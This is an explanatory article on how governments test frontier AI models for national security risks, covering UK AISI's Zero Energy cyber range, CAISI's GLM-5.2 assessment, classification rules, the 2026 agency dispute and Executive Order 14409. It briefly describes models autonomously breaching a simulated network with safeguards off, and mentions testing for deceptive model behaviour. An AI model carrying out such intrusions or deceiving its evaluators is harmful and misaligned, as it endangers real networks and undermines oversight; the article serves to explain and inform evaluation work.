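# Government national security evaluations of AI models: who builds them, how they are kept current, and how they relate to research evaluations

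## What a government national security evaluation is

Governments test artificial intelligence (AI) models to find out whether the models could help an attacker or a hostile state, mainly with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. They test frontier models, which are general-purpose systems at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The work of two government bodies is the best documented. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency. Universities, non-profit groups, contractors and the companies that develop the models also run tests, often by similar methods. Government testers differ mainly in that they hold secret information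 and must decide what to do about the results.

### One test, from start to score

An evaluation is any planned test of what a model can do or how well its protections work. In the simplest cyber evaluation, the tester builds a network that nobody depends on, connects a model to it, asks the model to find and exploit a flaw, and records whether it succeeds.

*Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which the AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published on 1 December 2026, describes a large example. UK AISI tested the models on Zero Energy, a cyber range, which is a simulated network for practising attacks. The range imitates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026). UK AISI built it with SpecterOps, an American security firm. The National Cyber Security Centre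 (NCSC), Britain's public authority on cyber defence, helped review the security design. The designers did not plant a route in. Each model started on a machine with hacking tools and a network connection, but no account on the company's systems. Without giving any hints, UK AISI asked it to recover the stored, scrambled form of the administrator's password for the research department's Windows machines, which would give it control of those machines.

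A run counted as solved only if the model reached that goal. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a model from OpenAI, solved the range in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, solved it in every run it finished, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The median is a better guide to what one attempt would take than the fastest run, which was featured in headlines and took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

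A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare models. CAISI took this approach in July 2026 when it assessed GLM-5.2, an open-weight model (one that anybody can download and run) from the Chinese company Z.ai. In NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a gap of 400 points on the capability scale corresponds to a tenfold difference in the odds of solving a task. If one model solves a task half the time, its odds are one to one, so a model 400 points higher would have odds of ten to one and solve it about 91% of the time. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall capability similar to that of an American model released about six months earlier, and its cyber capability similar to that of one released about four months earlier. UK AISI's comparison, on the AI Security Institute website, puts leading open models four to seven months behind in cyber, so the two governments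 roughly agree on this point.

UK AISI ran the Zero Energy tests with the models' cyber safeguards switched off. Safeguards are measures to stop a model from giving dangerous help: training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and monitoring users. A test without them measures the model's underlying ability, which matters because users find ways round safeguards and someone who stole the model could remove them. Such a test provides little evidence of what an ordinary customer could get the public product to do, so testers need to evaluate the safeguards separately, as CAISI did for GLM-5.2. That model's safeguards permitted help with developing cyber exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models CAISI used for reference. Even a good result would provide limited reassurance about an open-weight model, because anyone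 running a private copy can get round its safeguards.

A model may also fail because the tester did not bring out its full ability. Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools and computing time to bring out that ability. UK AISI acknowledged that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a human steering the model could each have improved the Zero Energy results, which it described as a minimum. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is therefore weaker evidence than GPT-6.2 Astra's success, because Sol might have succeeded with better elicitation.

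Success also needs careful interpretation. The simulated company had automated protection on its machines but no security staff watching for intruders, and UK AISI had turned off one of Windows' stronger defences for technical reasons. A mistake in the network's router also let the models reach protected services by a shorter path than the designers intended. Solving Zero Energy is still not trivial, but it isn't the same as being able to break into a well-defended company, and the NCSC warned readers not to confuse the two.

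UK AISI also did not measure uplift, which is how much better people do a harmful task with the model than without it. Measuring uplift requires human participants. One group attempts the task, or a harmless stand-in for it, with the model's help, a comparable group attempts it without, and the difference in their results is the uplift. A model that cannot finish an attack alone might still save a skilled attacker weeks, while one that can might not help an attacker who already knows everything it has to offer. In biology and chemistry, where people still have to do the laboratory work, uplift is often closer to the main concern than what a model can do alone.

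The last term, pre-deployment testing, means testing a model before its developer releases it, while there is still a chance to fix a problem or delay the launch. OpenAI said that UK AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*, a Turkish news report. By the time UK AISI published its results, the model had been on sale for two weeks, with what OpenAI described as stricter safeguards. The government can therefore know a result well before the public does, and the version it tested may differ from the version on sale.

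### Classification, clearance and the nuclear exception

Classification is a government's system for marking information whose release would damage national security and for limiting who may see it. The United States uses three levels, Confidential, Secret and Top Secret, according to how much harm a leak would do. A security clearance is the government's decision, after a background check, to trust a person with information up to a given level. Even with clearance, a person needs a reason to see particular material and must handle it on approved premises and computers. A classified test of an AI model therefore requires a model that runs on an approved system. CAISI's agreements with developers allow for this, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (2026).

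An evaluation can be sensitive because its tasks could reveal which weaknesses a government knows about, its answer key could contain the knowledge the test is meant to guard, or its scores could show an enemy which model is worth stealing. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, therefore calls for a classified process to decide which models have enough cyber ability to count as "covered frontier models", as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains. Much government testing is still unclassified. CAISI's remit, according to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to lead "unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security.

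Ordinary classification in the United States applies to information that the government owns, produces or controls, so a university biologist who works out something dangerous from published papers has not created a state secret. For nuclear weapons, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a separate category called Restricted Data, which the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 kept with a revised definition. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons unless the government has released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment somebody writes it down, even if that person has never held a clearance or seen a government document.

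Courts have not settled how far this binds private citizens, although the wording suggests that it does. In 1979 a federal judge barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb by Howard Morland, a journalist who had worked without access to classified files. The government dropped the case after similar material appeared elsewhere, and no higher court ruled on the principle. The rule still strongly constrains anyone building tests. An outside group can write and grade hard questions about computer security, but if it writes an accurate test on nuclear weapon design, the answer key and any correct answers from the model may be Restricted Data. Serious testing of models in this field therefore falls largely to the Department of Energy, its National Nuclear Security Administration and the national laboratories.

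### Why governments test at all

Governments hold threat information that others lack. Intelligence agencies know something of what hostile groups are attempting, and weapons laboratories know which technical steps are actually hard. Outside researchers have to guess at both, and may test for knowledge that would not help anyone build a weapon. In November 2024, the United States brought some of this expertise together in the taskforce on Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS). NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists among its first members the National Security Agency, the National Institutes of Health and ten Department of Energy national laboratories. By May 2026 the taskforce had participants from more than ten agencies.

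This advantage is greatest for nuclear weapons, where the law keeps others out, and probably smallest for cyber, where private firms see attacks every day. UK AISI chose a commercial partner for its hardest cyber range, which is consistent with a smaller advantage in that field.

Governments also have to act, and they prefer not to rely entirely on a company's account of its own product. The Prime Minister saw the Zero Energy findings before publication, according to TRT Haber. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that after the result, the NCSC urged organisations to disconnect systems that do not need the internet and to deal with vulnerabilities within hours instead of days. A university could have run a similar test, but its advice would have carried less authority.

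Some results go back to the developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment work. The assessment of GLM-5.2 served another purpose, since CAISI's remit includes judging rival states' systems and the course of international competition. That purpose is in slight tension with the others, because a body that also has to promote its country's industry may find it harder to publish bad news about that industry's products.

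### The bodies and their names, 2023 to 2026

The names have changed often enough to confuse anyone reading older documents.

- November 2023: the UK government set up the AI Safety Institute. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten other countries since then, France and Japan among them.
- Early 2024: the US Department of Commerce established the US AI Safety Institute within NIST. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the consortium of outside organisations that began alongside it.
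- 20 November 2024: the US institute announced TRAINS, just as the United States prepared to host the first meeting of an international network of such institutes.
- February 2025: the UK body became the AI Security Institute and kept its initials.
- June 2025: Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI.
- 5 May 2026: CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and put its completed evaluations at more than 40.
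- 29 May 2026: NIST dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name too, as MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026) records.
- 29 September 2026: President Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", a change that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Super Intelligence* page sets out. By 12 October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, CAISSI.
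- 24 October 2026: the UK government promised its institute an additional £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

The two institutes were in very different condition by the end of this period. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026, in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), that the American centre had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research and received $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The halt in publication was fairly recent, since the GLM-5.2 assessment had come out on 17 July. Two former officials also told the AP that the White House had become involved in supervising the centre and that staff had been asked to report informally to one of its offices. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* had reported a similar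 plan in October. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, though they broadly agree.

### Four kinds of tester

Government is one of four kinds of tester, and the four overlap. SpecterOps helped build a government test, and private contractors manage most of the American national laboratories. The testers differ mainly in what they know and whom they have to satisfy.

Research institutions usually have no special access to developers' models. In November 2026 New York State launched a testing programme at Binghamton University with more than 80 scientists and a share of a $500 million computing partnership. Despite these resources, the programme can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*. National governments have better access to unreleased models, but mostly because developers choose to cooperate. Developers often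 give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, while UK AISI, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress, has no legal power to demand a model.

Contractors are less independent because the client picks and pays them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI still rest entirely on companies' own evaluations or on vendors the companies select. "Entirely" is too strong, since the British and American governments also run tests, but the worry about selected vendors is fair. The same contractor looks more independent of the developer when a government is the client.

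The table gives the usual position of each; particular contracts and laws produce exceptions.

| Tester | Secret knowledge | Access to models | Independence | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government programmes | Strongest, through cleared staff and partner agencies | Often before release and with safeguards reduced, mostly by voluntary agreement | Do not sell the model, but need developers' goodwill and answer to politicians | Officials decide; classified findings stay closed |
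| Research institutions | Little, unless staff hold clearances | Public and open-weight models; unreleased ones only if a developer agrees | Often high, though funding or access can bring pressure | Usually the widest, within confidentiality terms and caution over dangerous detail |
| Contractors | Some, where staff and premises have clearance | Whatever the client supplies | Limited, because the client selects and pays | The client normally decides |
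| Developers | Little of the state's, but the fullest knowledge of their own model | Complete, from early versions onwards | Lowest, since they are judging their own product | Wide, but with a commercial reason to be selective; New York requires transparency reports from January 2027 |

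## Choosing which agency leads

A government that wants to test AI models has to decide which agency will run the tests. The United States began with a civilian standards body, gave nuclear questions to its weapons agency and, in June 2026, gave an intelligence agency the central role in its classified cyber testing. Britain set up an institute inside a ministry, and the European Union gave the job to a regulator. The decision largely determines which secrets the testers can use and how much the public learns. It also affects how readily companies hand over their models, since most do so voluntarily.

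### CAISI and its taskforce

NIST sets standards but does not regulate, and CAISI works similarly. The Commerce Secretary made CAISI industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI systems, according to NIST, but no statute sets out its duties. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed in July 2026 that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies is legally required to listen to it. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill then before the House of Representatives, would write CAISI's existing role into law, making CAISI harder for a hostile administration to abolish.

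Published figures for its budget differ, but both are small for the job. The AP reported $10 million, which is the yearly sum from Congress. Transformer arrived at about $15 million for 2026 by adding half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government computer systems.

CAISI has good people, including Paul Christiano, who used to lead OpenAI's work on making models behave as their designers intend. But its directors have not stayed long. In April 2026 the White House forced out Collin Burns, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, four days after he started. Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, wrote to the Commerce Secretary in August that many people blamed Burns's removal on the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and by November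 the head of NIST was also serving as acting director, ABC News reported.

The centre partly makes up for its small size by drawing on other agencies. It chairs TRAINS, whose founding members also included the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks. According to NIST, the members work together to develop new test methods and benchmarks, assess risks and carry out red-teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its weaknesses. The taskforce covers nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber threats, as well as critical infrastructure and conventional military capabilities. Evaluators from the other agencies can take part in CAISI's own tests.

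This gives a standards body access to secrets it does not hold, at little expense. For example, a CAISI tester who cannot judge whether a model's answer about a pathogen is dangerous can ask a government scientist with the right expertise. But members lend their staff and equipment, so an agency that loses interest or falls out with the Commerce Department can lend less.

### Britain's institute inside a ministry

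UK AISI is the closest comparison, as it is also civilian and also has no legal power over developers. According to its website, it tests models, briefs policymakers in Britain and allied governments, and funds outside research with more than £15 million in grants. The ministry, DSIT, said in its annual report for 2025 to 2026 that the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models. This figure is not comparable with CAISI's count of more than 40 evaluations, because one model can go through several evaluations.

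The UK government (2025) claimed in December that the institute had the largest testing team of any government-backed AI body. Transformer put the institute's staff at more than three times CAISI's and its funding at almost six times. The AP put the funding ratio at eight to one because it used the smaller American funding figure. Both ratios imply that Britain spends between $80 million and $90 million a year.

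UK AISI's larger budget and staff seem to show in its results. Developers often describe how they tested a new model in a document called a model card or system card. According to Transformer, OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models listed several vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none from CAISI. Developers decide what goes into these cards, however, so they may have left out findings that CAISI gave them.

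UK AISI is also better connected. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the Prime Minister on AI, and in September 2025 it appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, as interim director. That appointment brought intelligence experience into a civilian body without putting GCHQ in charge. UK AISI has the same legal weakness as CAISI but has done well with more money and more attention from ministers, so CAISI's troubles are poor evidence that a civilian body cannot do the work.

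### The European Union's regulator

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up its AI Office in early 2024. Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the Commission can require companies that sell general-purpose models in Europe to hand over documents, and it can fine companies that break the rules. It can also evaluate the models itself or appoint independent experts to do so. CAISI and UK AISI have no such powers and depend on agreements that a developer could decline to renew.

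The AI Office has weaker access to secret intelligence. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Union has no equivalent of the NSA or GCHQ. To learn what hostile groups are trying to do, the AI Office must ask national governments, which may not want to share, or rely on outside experts. A security agency also tests a model for a different reason than a regulator does. The agency wants to know how dangerous the model is, while the regulator has to establish whether the company has met its legal duties, with evidence that would survive a challenge in court. The same test might serve both purposes, but a classified test is awkward for a regulator because the company will want to see the evidence against it.

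### The nuclear weapons agency

NNSA covers one field, nuclear and radiological risk, and has almost no rivals there. The Department of Energy's *AI* page, which is undated but predates the changes of June 2026, says the department leads the government's testing of frontier models for these risks through NNSA. It also says the department helps coordinate assessments of chemical and biological threats.

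In October 2024, President Biden had specifically ordered NNSA to test AI models for nuclear and radiological risks. Section 3.3(f)(iii) of his *Memorandum on Advancing the United States’ Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called NSM-25, gave the Department of Energy 120 days to start building the ability to run these tests quickly and systematically, working closely with CAISI's predecessor and the NSA. NNSA was to run facilities for both classified and unclassified tests, using Restricted Data where necessary. It was to write automated tests, keep them up to date, and give experts a way to probe models by hand. It also had to work out the technical and legal arrangements for moving companies' models into those facilities securely.

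President Trump rescinded and replaced that memorandum, NSM-25, along with its associated guidance, on 5 June 2026, through section 3(f) of the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said "ideological mandates" had burdened the adoption of AI. These reasons are unrelated to nuclear testing.

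The public part of the new memorandum does not mention NNSA and contains no order to test models for nuclear risks. The Energy Secretary's role in it is to help plan computing facilities, protect AI companies from theft and apply AI to national security work. A classified annex, due by 3 September 2026, may contain a new testing order.

NNSA has probably kept the lead anyway. A presidential memorandum cannot repeal the statutory rules on Restricted Data, and NSPM-11 does not affect powers granted by statute. The agency also had practical experience by then, including work with Anthropic on a classifier that flags dangerous nuclear questions. But it no longer has a public order to cite, which would help most when agencies compete for money or disagree about who should see a model first. TRAINS is in a similar position, since NIST had presented the taskforce as a way of carrying out NSM-25.

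### The dispute of spring 2026

The NSA breaks codes, intercepts foreign communications and hacks foreign networks. It also helps protect the government's most sensitive systems, and its AI Security Center works with private companies. Its budget and staff numbers are secret. It has no general power to regulate AI developers, and until 2026 it took part in testing commercial models mainly as one of several TRAINS members.

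This changed after Anthropic found that its Mythos model could discover thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. The company delayed the general release and gave a preview to 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*. By May the NSA was testing the model too, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026).

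The Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates cyber policy from the White House, then proposed a large centre for evaluating new models. It wanted to place the centre in the office of the Director of National Intelligence, who oversees the American intelligence agencies. Commerce Department officials objected, according to a Washington Post report that MEXC quotes. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway*, by Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku, quotes one person who called the dispute a "knife fight". The Next Web's *The White House is at war with itself* describes a third faction, which was pro-industry and wary of testing no matter which agency ran it.

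CAISI suffered an early setback. By 11 May, the announcement of its new testing agreements, less than a week old, had disappeared from the department's website, Reuters reported in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). White House officials had told CAISI to take it down while they finished an executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Hindustan Times republished as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*.

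The argument for having an intelligence agency lead is the NSA's knowledge. Its staff break into networks as part of their job, so they can judge whether an attack devised by a model would work against a real target or only in an exercise. They also know what foreign hackers can already do, and a model is worrying mainly if it adds to that. An outside tester may overrate an exploit that the NSA has seen for years, or overlook one that would defeat an important defence. The NSA can also use secret vulnerabilities in its tests, which a civilian body could not safely do.

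The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that senior NSA officials also made a defensive argument, saying that flaws in the Pentagon's own systems would be much harder to find and repair without Mythos. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the NSA not to have early access to the most capable hacking tools.

The Commerce Department's best argument was that it already had a working programme. CAISI had a head start in expertise and infrastructure, as Lawfare noted, and its relations with OpenAI and Anthropic went back to the Biden administration. President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had made Commerce responsible for methods of evaluating models, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*. The NSA could contribute its knowledge through TRAINS without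 taking over. A civilian body can share more of its findings with the public and other researchers, who may then spot its mistakes. It can also cover biology and chemistry, where the NSA has no obvious advantage.

OpenAI sided with Commerce and called for CAISI to have more resources and responsibilities. The company knows CAISI's work well, so its praise deserves some weight, but it also has an interest in being tested by a body that cannot stop a release.

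Both candidates had a conflict of interest. The Commerce Department exists to promote American business, so some lawmakers have considered moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State, according to Transformer. The NSA wants to use the models it would judge. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, officials were testing whether Mythos could break into well-protected foreign networks. An agency with that purpose may prefer to keep a newly discovered software flaw secret, even though the software's users would want it fixed.

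The NSA has the stronger claim to judge how dangerous a model's cyber capabilities are, while Commerce has the stronger claim to run a programme that covers several fields and publishes some of its work. Himes wanted both involved, which is easier to defend than either side's full claim, but it is hard to settle which agency should decide when they disagree.

### Section 3 of Executive Order 14409

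On 2 June 2026, the White House decided which agency would lead on cyber. Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* had reported in May that officials favoured the intelligence community. The president rejected an earlier draft hours before he was due to sign it, partly because he feared it would slow American companies down. The final order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the NSA the most important decision but did not put an evaluation centre under the Director of National Intelligence.

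Section 3 of the order gives three departments 60 days, until 1 August, to do the work. The joint leads are the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the director of the NSA), and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through the director of CISA). They must consult three others, including the Commerce Department (acting through the director of NIST). The order does not mention CAISI.

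Clause (a) requires this group to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" that measures the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models, and to set the threshold above which a model becomes a covered frontier model. The group shares its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer has no right to see the assessment of its own model. The clause leaves the "determination" to the director of the NSA, who must consult a slightly different set of officials.

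| Office | Building the process and the voluntary framework | The determination in clause (a) |
|---|---|---|
| Director of the NSA | Shares the lead, for the Secretary of War | Decides |
| Director of CISA | Shares the lead, for the Secretary of Homeland Security | Consulted |
| Secretary of the Treasury | Shares the lead | Not named |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted, for the White House Chief of Staff | Consulted |
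| President's science and technology assistant | Consulted | Consulted |
| Director of NIST | Consulted, for the Secretary of Commerce | Not named |
| Other War Department officials | Not named | Consulted as appropriate |

Commerce therefore has a say in designing the process but is not guaranteed one in the determination. The Treasury shares responsibility for building a hacking benchmark but, oddly, has no role after that. The explanation is most likely political. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had pushed for security to count for more in model testing, and the Wall Street Journal described the order as a win for him and for Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director.

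The order's wording is unclear about what the NSA's director determines. Read strictly, "such a determination" refers to the threshold, because that is what the previous sentence tells the group to determine. Most readers have taken it to cover designating individual models as well. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, complained in Breaking Defense that even a developer who refuses to join the programme cannot refuse the label. His reading makes practical sense, since somebody has to apply the threshold and the order names nobody else to do it.

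Clause (b) requires the same group to design a voluntary framework with developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies as covered. If it does, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners.

Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 can be read as authorising a compulsory licence, clearance or permit for new AI models. This prevents officials from using section 3 to block a release, but it does not stop them from using other laws. Later in June the government used export controls to make Anthropic take its most advanced models offline for 19 days.

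The order's section covers only cyber testing. Biological, chemical and nuclear testing stayed with CAISI, TRAINS and NNSA. The order provided no new money, and the Congressional Research Service found it unclear which organisations should do the technical work of developing the benchmark. An NSA-led process could still rely heavily on CAISI's testers, even though the order gives their parent agency only an advisory role.

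### Who led in practice after June 2026

Within about a week of the signing, officials including Cairncross had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented the order. The Wall Street Journal reported that some people in the administration resented this because they thought the order had set up a new group to do what CAISI was already doing. CAISI continued testing internally. In July, Transformer described it as sidelined but also mentioned reports that it would have a "crucial" role in the new voluntary standards.

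The export-control episode suggests that which agency formally leads may matter less than access to the president. CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models only days before the government forced it offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. According to Transformer, those evaluations had little influence on the outcome, which depended on a contest between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. An NSA assessment might have had more influence, but it could also have made little difference.

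NSPM-11, issued three days after the order, further strengthened the NSA's role. It called for the agency's director, with the Secretary of War and the Director of National Intelligence, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI by 3 October 2026. These methods seem to be mainly for checking that systems the government uses are reliable and secure. The NSA now has a leading part in both this work and the separate task of measuring how much a commercial model could help an attacker.

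The White House announced that the framework had met its August deadline but kept the contents secret (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). At the end of the month, the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said his agency wanted access to all the models, but he did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). He also did not confirm that any developer had yet given the NSA an unreleased model, or that the voluntary scheme was fully running. ExecutiveGov's *Tim Kosiba* (2026) connects his remarks with the NSA's wish to acquire the best AI technology quickly, so his interest went beyond checking models for danger.

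The White House had told developers earlier in August that the programme would leave out open-weight models. That is a sizeable gap, because the leading open models were only a few months behind closed ones in cyber capabilities. CAISI's work on models such as GLM-5.2 is the obvious way to fill it, but the centre has had much less freedom to share its findings since June.

The intelligence agencies gained more influence in October, when President Trump made Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, head of a new "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate AI policy. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its vice-chairs include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a senior Pentagon official, and it has 120 days to report on risks and on standards for advanced models. Critics of CAISI's informal reporting line to the White House told the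 AP that officials might now alter or mute the centre's findings to please industry. Others hoped that being closer to the president would bring it more money and prominence, which could happen even if the critics are right.

By 3 December the task force was also setting dates for checks that the companies would arrange themselves. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year. As of 3 December, the United States had no single lead agency. The NSA had formal authority to decide on cyber, CAISI had most of the working agreements with developers, NNSA had the nuclear secrets, and the task force under the Director of National Intelligence was trying to coordinate policy.

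### Should one official set the standard and apply it?

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), objects that the order lets the director of the NSA both set the standard for a covered model and decide which models meet it. Nobody outside the process can check the result. If the benchmark contains a faulty task, or the threshold is too high or too low, the office that made the mistake would also have to notice it. A developer that disagrees may never see the assessment, so it has little basis for a challenge.

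The order requires the director to consult several other officials, but this is a weak check because the director can ignore them and most of them have no laboratory in which to repeat the test. The label does not compel a company to do anything, but it may have effects beyond the voluntary scheme, because an administration that is willing to use export controls might treat the label as a reason to use them.

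As a remedy, the federation proposes using federally funded research and development centres as independent assessors. A university, non-profit organisation or company runs each of these centres for a government sponsor under a long-term contract, and most of the national laboratories are centres of this kind. The proposal names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University. The Pentagon would choose qualified centres to act as intermediaries between the developers and the deciding agencies. Officials with security clearances would still make the final decision. In FedRAMP, a similar federal programme for cloud computing, outside assessors examine a service before an agency authorises its use.

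These centres are well suited to the work because they have cleared staff, secure buildings and experience in both AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts also restrict outside work, so they do not depend, as a commercial contractor might, on money from the companies whose models they would assess.

These centres are less independent of the government. The federation counts their existing relationships with the agencies that run the benchmarking as an advantage. Those relationships do speed up the work, but they make the centres less suited to catching the NSA's mistakes, particularly at the Institute for Defense Analyses, where the NSA sponsors the relevant centre. A centre sponsored by another part of government would be a better choice, and having two centres check the same result would be better still, if the government were willing to pay.

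According to the proposal, an extra assessor would take time and resources, but this would be manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and premises. That addresses the cost of setting them up, but each review would still take time. The government has at most 30 days with a model before other trusted partners receive it, so a ten-day assessment would use a third of that period if the agencies had to wait for it. Running the tests might be quick, since GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on UK AISI's hardest range took less than a day. Moving the model to a secure site, getting it to work with the right tools and arguing over doubtful results could easily take longer.

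Much of this delay is avoidable. A research centre could examine the benchmark and the threshold before any model arrives, then review individual decisions only when a developer disputes one or the score is close to the threshold. This approach would miss some errors that a full review of every model would catch, but it would fit the administration's timetable.

Publishing the threshold would take even less time. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points to export controls, under which the government has long published technical limits, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods secret. A published cyber threshold would let developers predict the NSA's decisions and question surprising ones. It would also tempt some of them to keep a model's measured ability just below the threshold. And it would not reveal whether the test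 was badly built, which only someone with access to the test could find out.

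## Dividing the test-building between government and research institutions

Writing the evaluation tasks takes people who know how an attack or a weapon is put together and people who know how to test a model, and few organisations employ both. UK AISI writes many of its own tests. NNSA has worked directly with a developer, while CAISI has relied on a contractor for at least one benchmark. Governments can also use benchmarks published by outside researchers.

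### Writing tests in house

By May 2024, six months after it opened, UK AISI had more than 600 private chemistry and biology questions and its own hacking challenges, according to its *Advanced AI evaluations at AISI* (2024). Experts wrote the questions, and the easiest covered biology found in any textbook.

The main reason to build these tests inside government is access to sensitive information. A good test starts from a realistic account of how someone could cause harm. UK AISI explained in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* (2024) that such accounts often depend on highly sensitive details about particular routes to harm and the people who might take them.

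Writing test questions in-house is slow and expensive. Drawing on their work at UK AISI, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen point out in *Early Insights from Developing Question-Answer Evaluations for Frontier AI* that open questions give a much fuller picture of what a model can do than multiple-choice questions, which software can mark easily. But for each open question, an expert also has to write a marking guide listing what a correct answer must contain. A second AI model then marks the answers against the guide, and human experts mark some of them too, to check that the model's marking is reliable.

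Testers can also use private tasks to check scores on public ones. If a model's training data included a public task and its solution, the model may score well from memory, a problem known as contamination. In 2024, UK AISI gave models both public and private hacking challenges and found that they did about equally well on each, so leaked solutions probably did not explain the public scores. In July 2026, NIST launched a platform that also grades models on data it keeps private (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*).

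UK AISI keeps its most sensitive questions private, but in May 2024 it released Inspect, the software that runs them, for free. A test in Inspect has a set of tasks, a procedure for the model to follow (including any tools it may use) and a method of scoring. Inspect records every step, so another tester can repeat the run or find out why a model failed. By June 2026 more than 240 people had contributed to the code, and a companion collection offered over 200 ready-made evaluations, according to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* (2026). The playbook covers less visible engineering, such as running untrusted code safely and tracking what each model costs to test.

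Many other testers have adopted Inspect. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, abandoned its own software after trying Inspect for three months. METR, a non-profit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete on their own, built its testing platform on Inspect. Other governments use it too. OpenUK's *Case study* describes this kind of collaboration as the software's main purpose.

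A shared tool makes it easier to divide the work. If a biologist at a non-profit writes a test in Inspect, a government can run it with few changes, perhaps adding secret questions of its own. But a fault in Inspect could distort results at several institutions at once, and their agreement would then be weaker evidence than it seemed. Because the code is open, outsiders have a decent chance of finding such a fault.

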